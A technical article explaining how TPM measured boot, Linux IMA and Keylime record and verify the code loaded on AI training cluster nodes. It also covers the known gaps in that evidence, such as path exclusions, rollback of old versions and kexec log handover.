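# Runtime Measurement of Code on AI Training Cluster Nodes with Linux IMA and Keylime

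## What boot evidence shows about a training node, and where it stops

Runtime measurement means recording a cryptographic hash of each piece of software a computer loads while it runs, so that another machine can compare the record with a list of approved software. A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes. On Linux, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records these hashes. Keylime, an open-source system, collects the records from many machines and checks them. A security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) signs a summary of each record so that any edits made in transit can be detected. In this procedure, called remote attestation, a machine uses signed evidence to prove to another machine what software it has loaded.

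The technique began with the boot process, when a computer starts its operating system. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, by Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), described the first system to extend these measurements from the boot firmware to ordinary Linux applications, and IMA grew out of that work. Later evidence still depends on boot evidence, so boot evidence comes first here, for a machine that trains AI models.

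### The training node and its layers of code

A training node is one server in a cluster, usually with several GPUs, the processors that do the training arithmetic. Large runs spread a single model over many nodes, which exchange results over a fast network.

In this invented example, a training node is one of 4,096 identical hosts. It boots a fixed operating-system image, then starts a container, a bundle of files that runs with its own view of the file system but shares the host's kernel. Inside the container, the node runs a script named train.py to launch its share of a distributed job in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. While the job runs, the node compiles some of its GPU code and reads checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) from a file system that all the hosts share.

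Between power-on and the first training step, the example node loads code in roughly this order:

| Layer | What it does | Where the example node gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | Starts the hardware and finds a bootloader | Flash memory on the motherboard |
| Bootloader and Linux kernel | Start and run the operating system | The fixed image |
| GPU driver | Gives programs access to the GPUs | The fixed image, after the kernel starts |
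| Container runtime | Sets up and starts the container | The fixed image |
| Python interpreter | Runs Python programs | The container |
| Libraries | PyTorch, plus the GPU vendor's arithmetic and networking code | The container |
| Training script | train.py, which defines the job | The container |
| GPU kernels | Small programs that run on the GPUs (no relation to the Linux kernel) | Partly the libraries, partly compilation during the run |

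### The TPM and its registers

A TPM has its own memory, which the host can reach only through a fixed set of commands. It is often a small chip on the motherboard, but it can also be code that runs in a protected mode of the main processor or, on a virtual machine, an emulation that the cloud provider runs. According to *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, a TPM lets an independent party find out whether someone has compromised the software that is supposed to keep a machine secure, but the TPM does not secure the machine.

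The part that matters for measurement is a set of platform configuration registers, or PCRs, of which a typical TPM has 24. Each holds one hash (or one per hash algorithm, if the TPM supports several). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register:

    PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and the digest is the hash of whatever the software is measuring. If a register starts at zero and the node measures three files with hashes a, b and c, the register then holds H(H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c). Measuring the same files in another order gives a different value, and no further extension restores the value the register held before b was added. Only a reboot clears the registers that matter here.

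The TPM concatenates the old register value with the new digest and hashes the result. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2024) incorrectly describes this step as an XOR of the two values followed by a hash. With XOR, anyone able to send digests to the TPM could pick one that cancels the current value and returns the register to a clean one. Concatenation prevents this because no digest can cancel the old value.

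A person can't tell from a single hash what software ran, so the software that extends a PCR also writes an entry to a log in ordinary memory. The log needs no protection because a checker can detect tampering by replaying it. The checker starts from zero, extends each digest in turn, and compares the result with the PCR. The two won't match if anyone has edited, deleted or reordered an entry. The checker then looks up each entry among its reference values, which are the known hashes of approved software. The design lets a machine enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

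### The quote and the keys behind it

A remote checker cannot read the PCRs itself and has no reason to trust a program on the node to report them. So it asks the TPM for a quote, which is a signed statement of the PCR values. The checker includes a new random number in each request, and the TPM signs that number along with the values. The tpm2-tools manual page for *tpm2_checkquote* gives preventing replay as the usual reason for the random number. Without it, a node could save a good quote and send it again later.

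The signature on a quote can be trusted only if the signing key is inside a real TPM, which two keys together establish. The endorsement key derives from a secret seed unique to the chip, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. That key can usually only decrypt, and a separate attestation key signs the quotes. The TPM restricts the attestation key to signing digests that the TPM itself has computed. It also puts a fixed marker at the start of every statement it generates, and it won't let the attestation key sign outside data that begins with that marker. A program with full control of the node therefore cannot get a forged quote signed.

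The checker must still confirm that the two keys are in the same TPM. It encrypts a secret with the public endorsement key and attaches the identity of the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if the attestation key is loaded in the same chip, so a correct reply shows that both keys are in one genuine TPM.

Boot evidence does not show which server the TPM is in. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security* documentation page, the endorsement certificate contains nothing that identifies the surrounding machine, and Keylime does not verify a node's identity by default. The operator of 4,096 hosts needs either an inventory that maps each key to a host or certificates from the server's manufacturer that provide the same link. Assurance is weaker for virtual machines, because no certification programme exists for virtual TPMs and the checker relies almost entirely on the cloud provider's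 word.

### Measured boot

The rule of measured boot is short. Before any stage of the boot hands control to another piece of code, it measures that code. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) makes this mandatory for firmware and fixes which PCR receives what. On the example node, with the common bootloader GRUB, it goes like this:

1. Power comes on, the TPM resets together with the main processor, and the processor runs the first block of firmware. No earlier code exists to measure this block, so the profile requires that only manufacturer-controlled means can change it.
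2. That block measures the rest of the motherboard's firmware into PCR 0. Hardware settings go into PCR 1, start-up code from plug-in cards into PCR 2, and the Secure Boot settings into PCR 7.
3. The firmware extends a separator into PCRs 0 to 7, which marks the end of its own phase, and then measures the bootloader into PCR 4.
4. GRUB extends its commands, including the kernel's command line, into PCR 8. Every file it reads, including the kernel itself, goes into PCR 9.
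5. A call named Exit Boot Services ends the firmware's control, and the Linux kernel takes over.

The GRUB assignments are a Linux convention, documented in UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*. The registry also lists PCR 10 for IMA and PCR 11 for systems that pack the kernel and its start-up files into one bundle. A checker can use PCR 8 to confirm from boot evidence alone that the kernel started with file measurement requested. For example, the sample log from an Ubuntu machine in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* contains the kernel options that switch IMA on.

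Boot evidence covers add-in hardware less completely. PCR 2 covers the code that a card supplies for the main processor to run during boot. The 2023 profile's rules for PCR 0 recommend, but do not require, measuring firmware that runs on a component's own processor. The recommendation applies to components that only the motherboard's firmware can update and that may affect trust in the machine, and to embedded components that can report their own hashes.

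Unlike measured boot, Secure Boot checks a signature on each stage and stops the boot if the signature is missing. According to Keylime's documentation, the signature alone is not enough. An attacker can install an old bootloader with a known flaw, and the firmware will accept it because an authorised vendor once signed it. A checker that compares hashes can reject it. Thijsman and colleagues tested a related case by booting an unknown kernel on a laptop that was to join a cluster run by Kubernetes, which assigns containers to machines. Their modified Keylime reported the failure within 7 seconds, and the cluster never delivered the laptop's credentials. They tested only one machine in a laboratory, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of machine.

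### An hour after a clean boot

Suppose the example node finishes booting at 09:00. The checker requests a quote, replays the log, and finds approved hashes for the firmware, bootloader and kernel. At 09:40 someone with administrator rights replaces train.py with a version that trains on different data. At 10:00 the job starts.

PCRs 0 to 9 do not change when someone replaces a file or launches a Python script, because no component extends them in either case. If the checker requests another quote at 10:05 with a new random number, it receives a valid signature over the same values as at 09:00. The random number proves that the TPM signed the quote a moment ago, but the values still describe the software that loaded during boot. A node that trains for three weeks without a restart will return the same values on the last day as on the first, whatever has happened on it in between.

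An operator can extend boot evidence to cover a node's whole fixed image, including the GPU driver and the container runtime. Linux can check every block of a read-only file system against a single root hash, and if that hash is on the kernel's command line, it is recorded in PCR 8. The boot record still doesn't cover the container, which is loaded after boot, or GPU kernels that the node has not yet compiled.

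Wisehart (2026) draws the same line in *Remote Attestation*, a practitioner's account of attesting a fleet of servers. He writes that boot attestation "does not ensure runtime security" and leaves attacks after boot to intrusion detection software. He claims that with boot attestation, an attacker's changes will not survive a reboot, or at worst will leave the host unusable. That guarantee is valuable, but it applies only to restarts, and training jobs are long because operators avoid restarts.

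Boot evidence is also the basis for trusting IMA's records. IMA is part of the kernel, so its records can be no more trustworthy than the kernel itself, which is why its log begins with a combined hash of the boot-time PCRs.

### What an outside checker would ask

An auditor, a customer or a regulator who wants to know what code trained a model would put questions like these about the example node:

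- Does the quote come from a genuine TPM, and is that TPM in the host it is supposed to be in?
- Which firmware, bootloader and kernel started, and with which options?
- Which GPU driver and container runtime loaded?
- Which container did the node start, and did anyone alter its files afterwards?
- Which version of train.py ran, with which Python modules and settings?
- Which GPU kernels ran, and from what source did the node compile them?
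- Which checkpoint did the job read?
- Did the other 4,095 hosts run the same code?

Boot evidence identifies the firmware, bootloader and kernel that a node booted. With an inventory of keys, it also identifies the TPM, and with a root hash on the kernel command line, it covers the driver and the runtime. It does not cover the container, the script, the GPU kernels or the checkpoint.

Runtime measurement is meant to fill part of that gap by detecting software changes made after boot. These could come from an intruder with administrator rights, an employee who edits a library on a handful of nodes, or an engineer who forgot to remove a debugging patch. In Keylime's threat model, the adversary controls the network and the node's files and memory, but not the TPM, the firmware or the kernel.

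Those three have to be out of an attacker's reach because they produce the evidence. Altered firmware could extend the hash of the approved version while running something else. The Trusted Computing Group calls the lowest components roots of trust, and defines them as elements that one must trust because their misbehaviour is not detectable. A checker can at least compare the kernel's hash with a reference value, but that hash describes the kernel as it loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in an approved kernel after boot, the boot registers keep their good values, and the attacker now controls the code that writes IMA's records.

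Trust in the hardware is easier to justify for some checkers than for others. A company that attests its own cluster chose and installed the machines itself, and it mostly worries about intruders. An outside checker has to trust hardware held by the company it is checking. Manufacturers' certificates and physical inspection can support that trust, but the node's own logs cannot.

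## How IMA records a file when it is used

The boot registers of the example node did not change when someone replaced train.py at 09:40. IMA records code loaded after boot, which those registers do not cover. Sailer and colleagues designed it at IBM so that a remote party could receive a list of all the code a running Linux machine had loaded and tell whether the list was complete, current and unaltered. They wanted it to work on ordinary hardware, with a standard TPM and a lightly modified kernel. They also chose not to interfere with the machine, so the kernel records a bad program and then runs it, and the remote party decides what to conclude. They thought the design better suited to finding integrity bugs than to full verification, because an operating system cannot know what an application will do with the data it reads.

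### From the use of a file to a record

Take the Python interpreter, /usr/bin/python3.12, on its first launch after a boot. The kernel calls IMA from hooks, which are fixed points in its code that it passes through before it completes an operation. Policy rules refer to the hooks by name, and four of them account for nearly everything on a training node:

- BPRM_CHECK, when a process asks the kernel to run a program.
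- MMAP_CHECK, when a process maps a file into its memory with permission to execute it. Linux loads shared libraries this way.
- FILE_CHECK, when a process opens a file.
- MODULE_CHECK, when the kernel loads a module, a piece of code (often a hardware driver) that becomes part of the running kernel.

The Linux kernel documentation (2008) lists others, among them hooks for firmware, for signing keys and for the start of a new kernel. Launching the interpreter triggers BPRM_CHECK, and the rest goes like this:

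1. The kernel compares the hook, the file and the user with its list of rules, the IMA policy. If no rule asks for a measurement, IMA does nothing more.
2. The kernel looks at a flag it keeps in memory for this file. If it has measured the file since boot and nobody has changed the file, it stops here.
3. It reads the whole file and computes its hash, SHA-256 on the example node.
4. It puts the hash and the file's path into a record, and then hashes the record too. The result is the record digest.
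5. It looks for that digest in a table of the digests already in the log. If it finds a match, it drops the new record.
6. It appends the record to the log and extends PCR 10 with the record digest.
7. The interpreter starts.

The order matters. By the time a malicious program gains control, the TPM already holds its digest.

Once the interpreter runs, the loader maps the C library, and Python maps PyTorch's shared libraries when it imports PyTorch. Mapping each library triggers the MMAP_CHECK hook, and IMA records each one separately.

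Sailer and colleagues timed the steps on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4. Checking a file the kernel had already measured added 0.08 microseconds, and more than 99.9% of calls were for such files. A new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, most of it spent on the TPM and the new log entry. Hashing ran at about 80 MB per second, so a one-gigabyte GPU library would have taken about 12 seconds. Processors hash much faster now, but the kernel still has to read every byte of every library at the first launch after a boot.

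### Reading a policy line by line

The kernel has a built-in policy named tcb, for trusted computing base, the software that a machine's security depends on. An operator turns it on by adding ima_policy=tcb to the kernel's command line. This is a shortened version, as the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* page gives it (the full one has thirteen exclusions). The kernel skips lines that start with #, which here explain the rule below them:

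    # the proc file system
    dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
    # the sysfs file system
    dont_measure fsmagic=0x62656572
    # the tmpfs file system
    dont_measure fsmagic=0x1021994
    # shared libraries
    measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
    # programs
    measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
    # files that root reads, by effective user
    measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ euid=0
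    # files that root reads, by real user
    measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=0
    # kernel modules
    measure func=MODULE_CHECK
    # firmware that the kernel loads from disk
    measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
    # new IMA policies
    measure func=POLICY_CHECK

Each rule is an action followed by conditions that must all hold. The kernel checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that determines whether to measure the file, so the exclusions come first.

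The three exclusions match file systems by a number that identifies their type. The kernel generates the contents of proc and sysfs files each time a program reads them, so no reference value could exist for them. The tmpfs file system, however, keeps ordinary files in memory, including programs, and its exclusion leaves them all out of the log.

The rules for libraries and programs apply to every user, but the FILE_CHECK rules apply only to root, the administrator account. There are two FILE_CHECK rules because Linux tracks a process's real and effective user separately. The caret means that other permissions may be requested along with read, so the rules also match a file that root opens for both reading and writing.

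On the example node, the rules match as follows:

| What the node loads | Rule it matches |
| --- | --- |
| GPU driver, the part inside the kernel | MODULE_CHECK |
| Firmware that the driver loads from disk for the GPU | FIRMWARE_CHECK |
| Container runtime and Python interpreter | BPRM_CHECK |
| C library, PyTorch's compiled libraries, the GPU vendor's libraries | MMAP_CHECK |
| Configuration files that root's services read | FILE_CHECK |
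| train.py, which Python opens as an ordinary file | FILE_CHECK, but only if the job runs as root |

In the last row, the log has no record of train.py if the job runs as an ordinary user. If the job runs as root, the log records train.py, but the same rule also measures every data file and checkpoint the job opens. The kernel then hashes each of these files in full, and no list of approved software will contain their hashes. For this reason, the IMA documentation advises measuring only stable, mostly read-only files. Operators can narrow a rule by file system, by user, or by the labels that security modules such as SELinux attach to files and processes.

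Without an ima_policy option on the command line, the kernel starts with no rules. The kernel documentation prints a list much like the one above under the heading "default policy", which can be mistaken for rules that the kernel loads by default. If IMA is compiled in but no policy is loaded, the log contains only the boot aggregate.

Operators can also replace the built-in rules with a policy in /etc/ima/ima-policy, which the system loads at start-up. Depending on how the kernel was built, root may be able to add more rules later. A verifier therefore needs to know which rules were in force before it can conclude anything from a missing record. An optional rule makes the kernel refuse any policy file without a valid signature. Without that rule, root can write new rules directly to the kernel, and older kernels don't record this. Two Linux kernel changes from August 2026 let the kernel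 record the text submitted as a policy before parsing it, and the full set of rules once they take effect.

### Measurement, appraisal and audit

The first word of each rule selects one of three functions. "Measure" produces the log entries described so far. "Appraise" makes the kernel check the file and refuse to open or run it if the check fails. "Audit" writes the file's hash into the system's ordinary audit log, along with the process, user and command that used the file.

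| Function | What happens to a modified library | What it needs | Where the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | It runs, and the log gains a record | A TPM and an outside verifier | Kernel log, protected by PCR 10 |
| Appraisal | The kernel blocks it | A hash or signature stored with each file | Error messages on the node |
| Audit | It runs, and the audit log gains a line | The audit service | A log file on the node |

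IMA measurement relates to appraisal as measured boot relates to Secure Boot. Appraisal acts locally and provides no proof to anyone outside the node.

For appraisal, the kernel keeps a plain hash or a signature as a reference in an extended attribute, a small label that the file system stores with the file. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* page, when a program legitimately writes to a file that carries a plain hash, the kernel updates the hash as the last writer closes the file. It does the same for an intruder who has a system administrator's rights. Under the built-in appraise_tcb policy, which covers all files that root owns, the replacement train.py written at 09:40 would get a correct new hash and pass. Plain hashes therefore mostly catch changes made while the machine is off. Signatures protect better because the private key can stay on another machine, so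 an intruder on the node can't sign a changed file.

Appraisal also doesn't check file names. If someone renames a signed copy of mv (which moves files) to rm (which deletes them), the kernel will still run it. A measurement record would at least contain the mismatched name.

On a training cluster, measurement is more practical than appraisal, at least to begin with. If appraisal blocks one library on one of 4,096 hosts, perhaps because of a missing label, the whole distributed job can stop. Measurement lets the job keep running, and the verifier decides what to do. One rule set can also combine measurement and appraisal.

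### What a record contains

IMA calls the layout of a record a template. The default is ima-ng, which holds the file's hash and its path. The template ima-sig adds the file's signature. In the text form of the log, an ima-ng record takes one line, in this order:

    10 <record digest> ima-ng sha256:<file hash> /usr/bin/python3.12

The kernel also offers a binary form, which a verifier needs for exact recomputation. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* page sets out its fields, filled in here for the interpreter:

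| Field | Size in bytes | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCR number | 4 | 10 |
| Record digest | 20 for SHA-1, 32 for SHA-256 | Hash of the record's data, the last three rows |
| Template name, with its length | 4 + 6 | ima-ng |
| Length of the data | 4 | 68 |
| File hash, with its length and algorithm | 4 + 8 + 32 | "sha256:", an end mark, the hash |
| Path, with its length | 4 + 20 | /usr/bin/python3.12, an end mark |
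| Signature, in ima-sig only | 4 + 9 + 256 for a 2048-bit RSA key | Key identifier, algorithm, signature |

The record digest covers the file hash, the path and any signature, so nobody can alter any of these in transit unnoticed. The path still isn't trustworthy, because the kernel may have reached the file through a link, and whoever put the file there chose its name. The IMA documentation treats the path as a hint for finding the right entry in a list of approved hashes.

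According to the same page, the choice between the templates depends on whether the verifier has a list of approved hashes. If it does, the signature adds nothing. Otherwise, the signature shows that a known party signed the file, but, as with Secure Boot, an outdated version's signature is equally valid.

Neither format has a field for the time, the process or the user. The order of the records is the only timing information in the log, though a verifier that collects it at 09:00 and 09:05 can tell that a new record was added between those times. An auditor who wants to know which job loaded a library usually looks in the audit function's log, which the TPM does not protect.

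The first record is always the boot aggregate. Its path field contains boot_aggregate instead of a path, and its hash is computed over PCRs 0 to 9. A verifier that has checked the boot registers can recompute this hash and confirm that the runtime log belongs to that boot.

The boot aggregate depends on the TPM being ready before IMA starts, but some TPMs, including ones attached over the common SPI bus, become available too late. IMA then reports that it found no TPM and continues without one, so no register protects the log. In August 2026, the Linux kernel gained an option to start IMA slightly later on such machines. The option also changes the name of the first record, so a verifier can detect that IMA started late and may have missed files the kernel used before then.

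### Replaying the log against PCR 10

The arithmetic is the extend operation that the boot registers use, with the record digest in place of a file's hash:

    PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ record digest)

Real SHA-256 values are 64 characters long, so a toy hash makes the steps easier to follow. Let H join two two-digit numbers into one four-digit number and give the remainder after division by 97. PCR 10 starts at 00, and the three records have the digests 12, 45 and 78:

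| Record | Digest | Joined with the old value | PCR 10 afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boot_aggregate | 12 | 0012 | 12 |
| /usr/bin/python3.12 | 45 | 1245 | 81 |
| A PyTorch library | 78 | 8178 | 30 |

The TPM signs a quote with PCR 10 = 30. The verifier receives the quote and the log, repeats the three steps, gets 30 as well, and accepts the log as a true copy.

Suppose the interpreter with digest 45 had been tampered with. An intruder who controls the node edits the log so that the second record describes the approved interpreter, whose digest is 46. The verifier computes 12 as before, then gets 82 from 1246 and 33 from 8278. The quote contains 30, so the check fails. Deleting the second record doesn't help either, since 1278 leaves 17. The intruder also can't set the TPM's register to 33 or 17, and can only extend it from 30.

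In the toy example, which divides by 97, the intruder could look for a third record that brings the total back to 30. A digest of 75 would work, because 8275 leaves a remainder of 30. With SHA-256, nobody knows a way to find one in any feasible time. Even with such a digest, the intruder would need a record that hashes to it and describes approved software.

Besides replaying the log, the verifier must recompute each record digest from the file hash and path logged with it. If an intruder changes only the readable file hash and leaves the digest at 45, a replay over the digests still ends at 30, but the recomputed digest does not match the logged one.

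The hash function the verifier uses to recompute digests depends on the kernel and the TPM. IMA originally computed SHA-1 record digests. Older kernels extended the SHA-256 bank (the TPM's set of registers for that algorithm) with the SHA-1 digest padded with zeros, so the log is no stronger than SHA-1. Newer kernels compute each bank's digest with that bank's algorithm, but for some years the log showed only the SHA-1 digest, so a verifier using the SHA-256 bank had to compute digests from the record data. Linux 6.10 added a separate log file for each bank.

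Timing can also cause a harmless mismatch. The kernel appends a record to the log before it extends the PCR, and the TPM may produce a quote between the two steps. The log may also grow after the TPM signs the quote but before a program on the node reads the log. In both cases, the log can contain records that the quoted value does not yet include, but the quoted value never includes a record that is missing from the log. In the toy example, the verifier might receive a quote of 81 together with all three records. It replays the first two records, reaches 81, and leaves the third for the next round. That round can start from 81 instead of zero, since the earlier records cannot change without a mismatch.

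### One record per file per boot

Recording a library each time a process loaded it would fill the log with duplicates, so the kernel records an unchanged file only once. The original design by Sailer and colleagues already did this. Their kernel marked a measured file "dirty" whenever a program opened it for writing, and hashed it again at its next use. If the hash had changed, the kernel added a new record to the log and kept the old one.

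One test used lrk5, a Linux rootkit (a set of tools that hides an intruder's presence). On the clean machine, record 110 was for syslogd, the program that writes system logs. After the attack, the list still had that record, but it also had a second one for syslogd, number 525, with a different hash. A verifier that has the approved hash can detect that the file changed and roughly when in the sequence the new version first ran.

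Current kernels keep a flag for each file and a table of everything logged, as the 2004 design did. The 2004 table held file hashes, so a copy of a known program under another name produced no new record. The table now holds record digests, which cover the path, so a copy at a new path gets a record.

Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign discussed this behaviour on the linux-integrity mailing list in February 2025. He and his colleagues had been testing IMA and Keylime in a simulated deployment, and he reported two cases in which running a program leaves no entry in the log.

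Keylime lets operators exclude paths from checking, such as a scratch directory. When a program first runs there, the kernel records it, but Keylime ignores the record because of the path. If someone then moves the file elsewhere on the same file system and runs it again, the kernel adds no new record because the file is still flagged as measured, so Keylime never checks it.

The second involves an outdated version. A machine runs version 1 of a program, and later the patched version 2 at the same path, so the log has a record for each. If someone then puts version 1 back and runs it, no third record appears. (Wang also objected that a script leaves a different record depending on whether a user runs it directly or passes it to an interpreter.)

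Roberto Sassu, one of IMA's developers, replied that IMA gives no guarantees about paths. He argued that a process can be harmed by the data it reads, regardless of where that data was stored. An earlier set of patches to protect directories had made no progress. On the outdated version, he agreed that IMA lacked good rollback detection. Recording outdated programs again might provide it, but the developers had not yet found a solution.

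Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, at first doubted the second case. She wrote that a software update normally creates a new file, which the kernel measures on first access. Wang (2025) answered with test results in which restoring the old version at its old path never added a third entry, whether or not the file system treated it as a new file. The kernel does hash the restored file, but its hash and path are identical to those of the first record, so the kernel finds a match in its table of record digests and discards the result as a duplicate. Zohar mentioned an older idea of letting the per-file flag expire after a set time, and said she would welcome a patch.

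Sassu's argument about paths seems right to me as far as IMA goes, because the moved program's hash was in the log all along. The verifier lost this information by skipping the record. The remedy is to avoid path exclusions wherever possible, or to put scratch directories on a separate file system, because a move between file systems creates a new file and so a new record. An expiring flag would also help, since the kernel would measure the moved file again and log its new path. It would not help with the outdated version, where the table discards the record. The kernel build option CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE turns the table off, but makes the log longer.

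On the example node, the second case is more likely, because the host's own software changes only with a new image, which requires a reboot, while containers change without one. If a job uses an old PyTorch on Monday, a patched one on Wednesday and the old one again on Friday, IMA adds nothing to the log on Friday. The log shows that both versions have run since boot, but not which ran last. If a verifier removes the old hash from its approved list and rechecks the whole log, it will fail every host that has run the old version since boot, even if the host no longer uses it, until that host reboots. Rebooting hosts after a security patch is inconvenient, but it starts a new log, which will include the old version only if it runs again.

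The per-file flag has also had flaws. An August 2026 change makes the kernel clear the flag as soon as a program asks to truncate (shorten) a file, so that IMA measures the file again at its next use.

### Violation records

A hash describes a file at one moment, so if one program writes to the file while another reads it, the reader may get something other than what the kernel hashed. IMA looks for two patterns. In the first, called open writers, a program opens a file for reading while another program already has it open for writing. In the second, called "time of measure, time of use" (ToMToU), a program opens a file for writing while another still has it open for reading after a measurement.

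In either case the kernel adds a violation record. The record's digest in the log is all zeros, but the kernel extends PCR 10 with all ones. A verifier replaying the log must make the same substitution, or its result won't match PCR 10. The kernel also adds a violation record when a rule requires a digest from fs-verity, a kernel feature that checks large files block by block, and the file has none.

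In the harsher 2004 design, the kernel extended the PCR with a random number and then discarded the number, so no log could match the PCR again until a reboot. Sailer and colleagues assumed that the behaviour that triggered this response was always malicious, and reported that normal use never triggered it. However, their prototype measured programs, libraries, modules and shell scripts, while IMA's tcb policy also measures whatever root reads, and violations are common under that policy. For example, the IMA documentation describes an open-writers event that occurs when someone runs grep, a text search tool, on the audit log while the audit service is writing to it.

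A training node would record the same violation whenever root reads the log of a running job. These records have no bearing on the code that ran, but they can lead to a verifier being set to tolerate violations, and it may then overlook one on a file that matters. It is better to use rules that exclude log files from measurement, and the kernel documentation gives examples that use SELinux labels. Zohar (2025), in *ima: additional ToMToU violation tests*, wrote that multiple violations bring no benefit for attestation and only clutter the logs, and she prepared kernel patches to limit them.

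IMA violations concern files that programs have open. Altering code in memory after the kernel has measured it does not trigger a violation or change the log.

### Reboot and kexec

IMA keeps the log in kernel memory, so a reboot erases it. The reboot also resets PCR 10 to zero, and IMA then starts a new log with the next boot aggregate as its first entry.

This leaves a gap between checks, which Sailer and colleagues described. An intruder can take over a machine just after it passes a check, carry out the attack, and reboot before the next check. The machine then starts in a clean state with the same list as before. Sailer and colleagues proposed including in the list a TPM counter that only increases. Quotes from current TPMs already contain a count of resets, signed together with the PCR values. An auditor can compare the counts at the start and end of a three-week run to tell whether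 one log covers the whole run.

Operators of large servers often avoid full reboots because the firmware can take many minutes to start. Linux offers kexec, which starts a new kernel directly from the old one and skips the firmware. Kexec does not reset the hardware, so PCR 10 keeps its old value, but the new kernel starts with an empty log unless it receives the old one. The verifier needs the old records followed by the new ones to reproduce the value of PCR 10. A kernel built with CONFIG_IMA_KEXEC can pass the old log to the new kernel in memory. Otherwise, the verifier cannot check the log against PCR 10 until the next full reboot.

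For years, this handover could lose log entries. kexec first loads the new kernel into memory and later executes it, and the old kernel copied the log during the first step. According to Torvalds's merge message for the fix, which includes a summary by Zohar, the copy lacked entries for any files that IMA measured between the two steps, so the log no longer matched the PCR. A machine that had not been tampered with would then fail its check, and a longer delay between the steps made this more likely. The kernel now copies the log at the second step, but the Linux 6.12 series, which many servers run, received this fix only in June 2026. If the reserved memory is too small, the kernel still copies only as much of the log as fits, and the replay will fail.

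kexec also weakens the boot evidence, since PCRs 0 to 9 still describe the kernel that the firmware started and not the one that is running. Under the tcb policy the log will usually have a record of the new kernel's file, because root opened it, but with nothing to mark it as a kernel that then took over, and without its command line. Three extra rules fill this in:

    measure func=KEXEC_KERNEL_CHECK
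    measure func=KEXEC_INITRAMFS_CHECK
    measure func=KEXEC_CMDLINE

When kexec loads a new kernel, IMA can measure the kernel, its initramfs and its command line. IMA records the command line with the ima-buf template, which stores the text as well as its hash, so a verifier can read the options and see whether the new kernel started with an IMA policy. An operator who never uses kexec can disable it until the next reboot.

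## How Keylime turns a log into a verdict

IMA keeps its log in the node's memory and does not transmit it, so other software has to fetch the log and a quote from each of the 4,096 hosts, decide which hosts pass, and raise an alarm about the rest. Keylime splits this work among four programs, only one of which runs on the node.

A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built Keylime for organisations that rent servers from cloud providers. Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016) explained in *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* that few such customers used TPMs because the standards were complex, a chip could need more than half a second to produce one signature, and a physical chip was of little use to someone renting only a virtual machine. "Bootstrapping" means giving a new server its first secret once it has passed a check, and "maintaining trust" means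 checking the server repeatedly after that. The group aimed to react to a change within one second. Other security software did not need TPM support, because it used ordinary keys and Keylime notified it when the holder of a key failed a check.

The prototype, about 5,000 lines of Python, verified up to 2,500 quotes per second and added about two seconds to the start of a new virtual machine. It detected a violation in as little as 110 milliseconds, though the delay depends mostly on how often the verifier requests a quote.

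### The four parts

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Every training node | Gets quotes from the TPM, reads the logs and hands both over |
| Registrar | A server outside the training nodes | Stores each TPM's public keys under the agent's identifier |
| Verifier | A server outside the training nodes | Checks the evidence, decides whether the node passes and sends revocation messages |
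| Tenant tool | The operator's machine | Adds and removes nodes, checks TPM certificates and uploads runtime policies |

In cloud computing, a "tenant" is a customer who rents machines. Keylime's command-line tool is named after the customer's role in the 2016 design.

Keylime's design assumes that an intruder may control the agent. The agent only carries messages, so a compromised agent can withhold or corrupt evidence, but the TPM's signature exposes any edit to existing records. The registrar and the verifier have no such safeguard, so the operator has to protect them separately.

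### Enrolment

Keylime can establish by itself that an attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. It leaves the operator to establish which server the TPM is in. On the example node, enrolment goes like this:

1. The agent has the TPM create a new attestation key, as it does at every start. It also takes an identifier, either a random one or one that the operator has configured.
2. The agent sends the registrar this identifier, the public halves of the attestation key and the endorsement key, and the endorsement certificate.
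3. The registrar encrypts a fresh secret that only a TPM holding both keys can recover.
4. The agent has the TPM recover the secret, uses it to compute a keyed hash of the identifier, and returns the result.
5. The registrar computes the same hash. If the two agree, it marks the attestation key as valid for that identifier.
6. With the tenant tool, the operator checks the endorsement certificate against a store of manufacturers' certificates, then adds the node to the verifier together with a runtime policy.

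The keyed hash doesn't prove that the identifier is correct, because the agent supplied the identifier. According to Keylime's security documentation, no chain of trust extends to the agent, so nobody can rely on it to report the correct identifier.

A wrong identifier matters because the verifier uses it to choose the runtime policy. Suppose the cluster also has login servers, and their policy allows compilers and debuggers because staff may run them there. If an intruder enrolled a training node under a login server's identifier, the verifier would check the node's log against the login server policy and accept a debugger that it should have rejected. If a login server were enrolled under a training node's identifier, the verifier would fail a healthy server.

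The operator can prevent this by checking each key against an inventory. Someone must update the inventory whenever a technician replaces a motherboard, because the new board usually comes with a different TPM. If the manufacturer has issued device identity certificates, Keylime can tie the attestation key directly to a certificate that contains the server's serial number.

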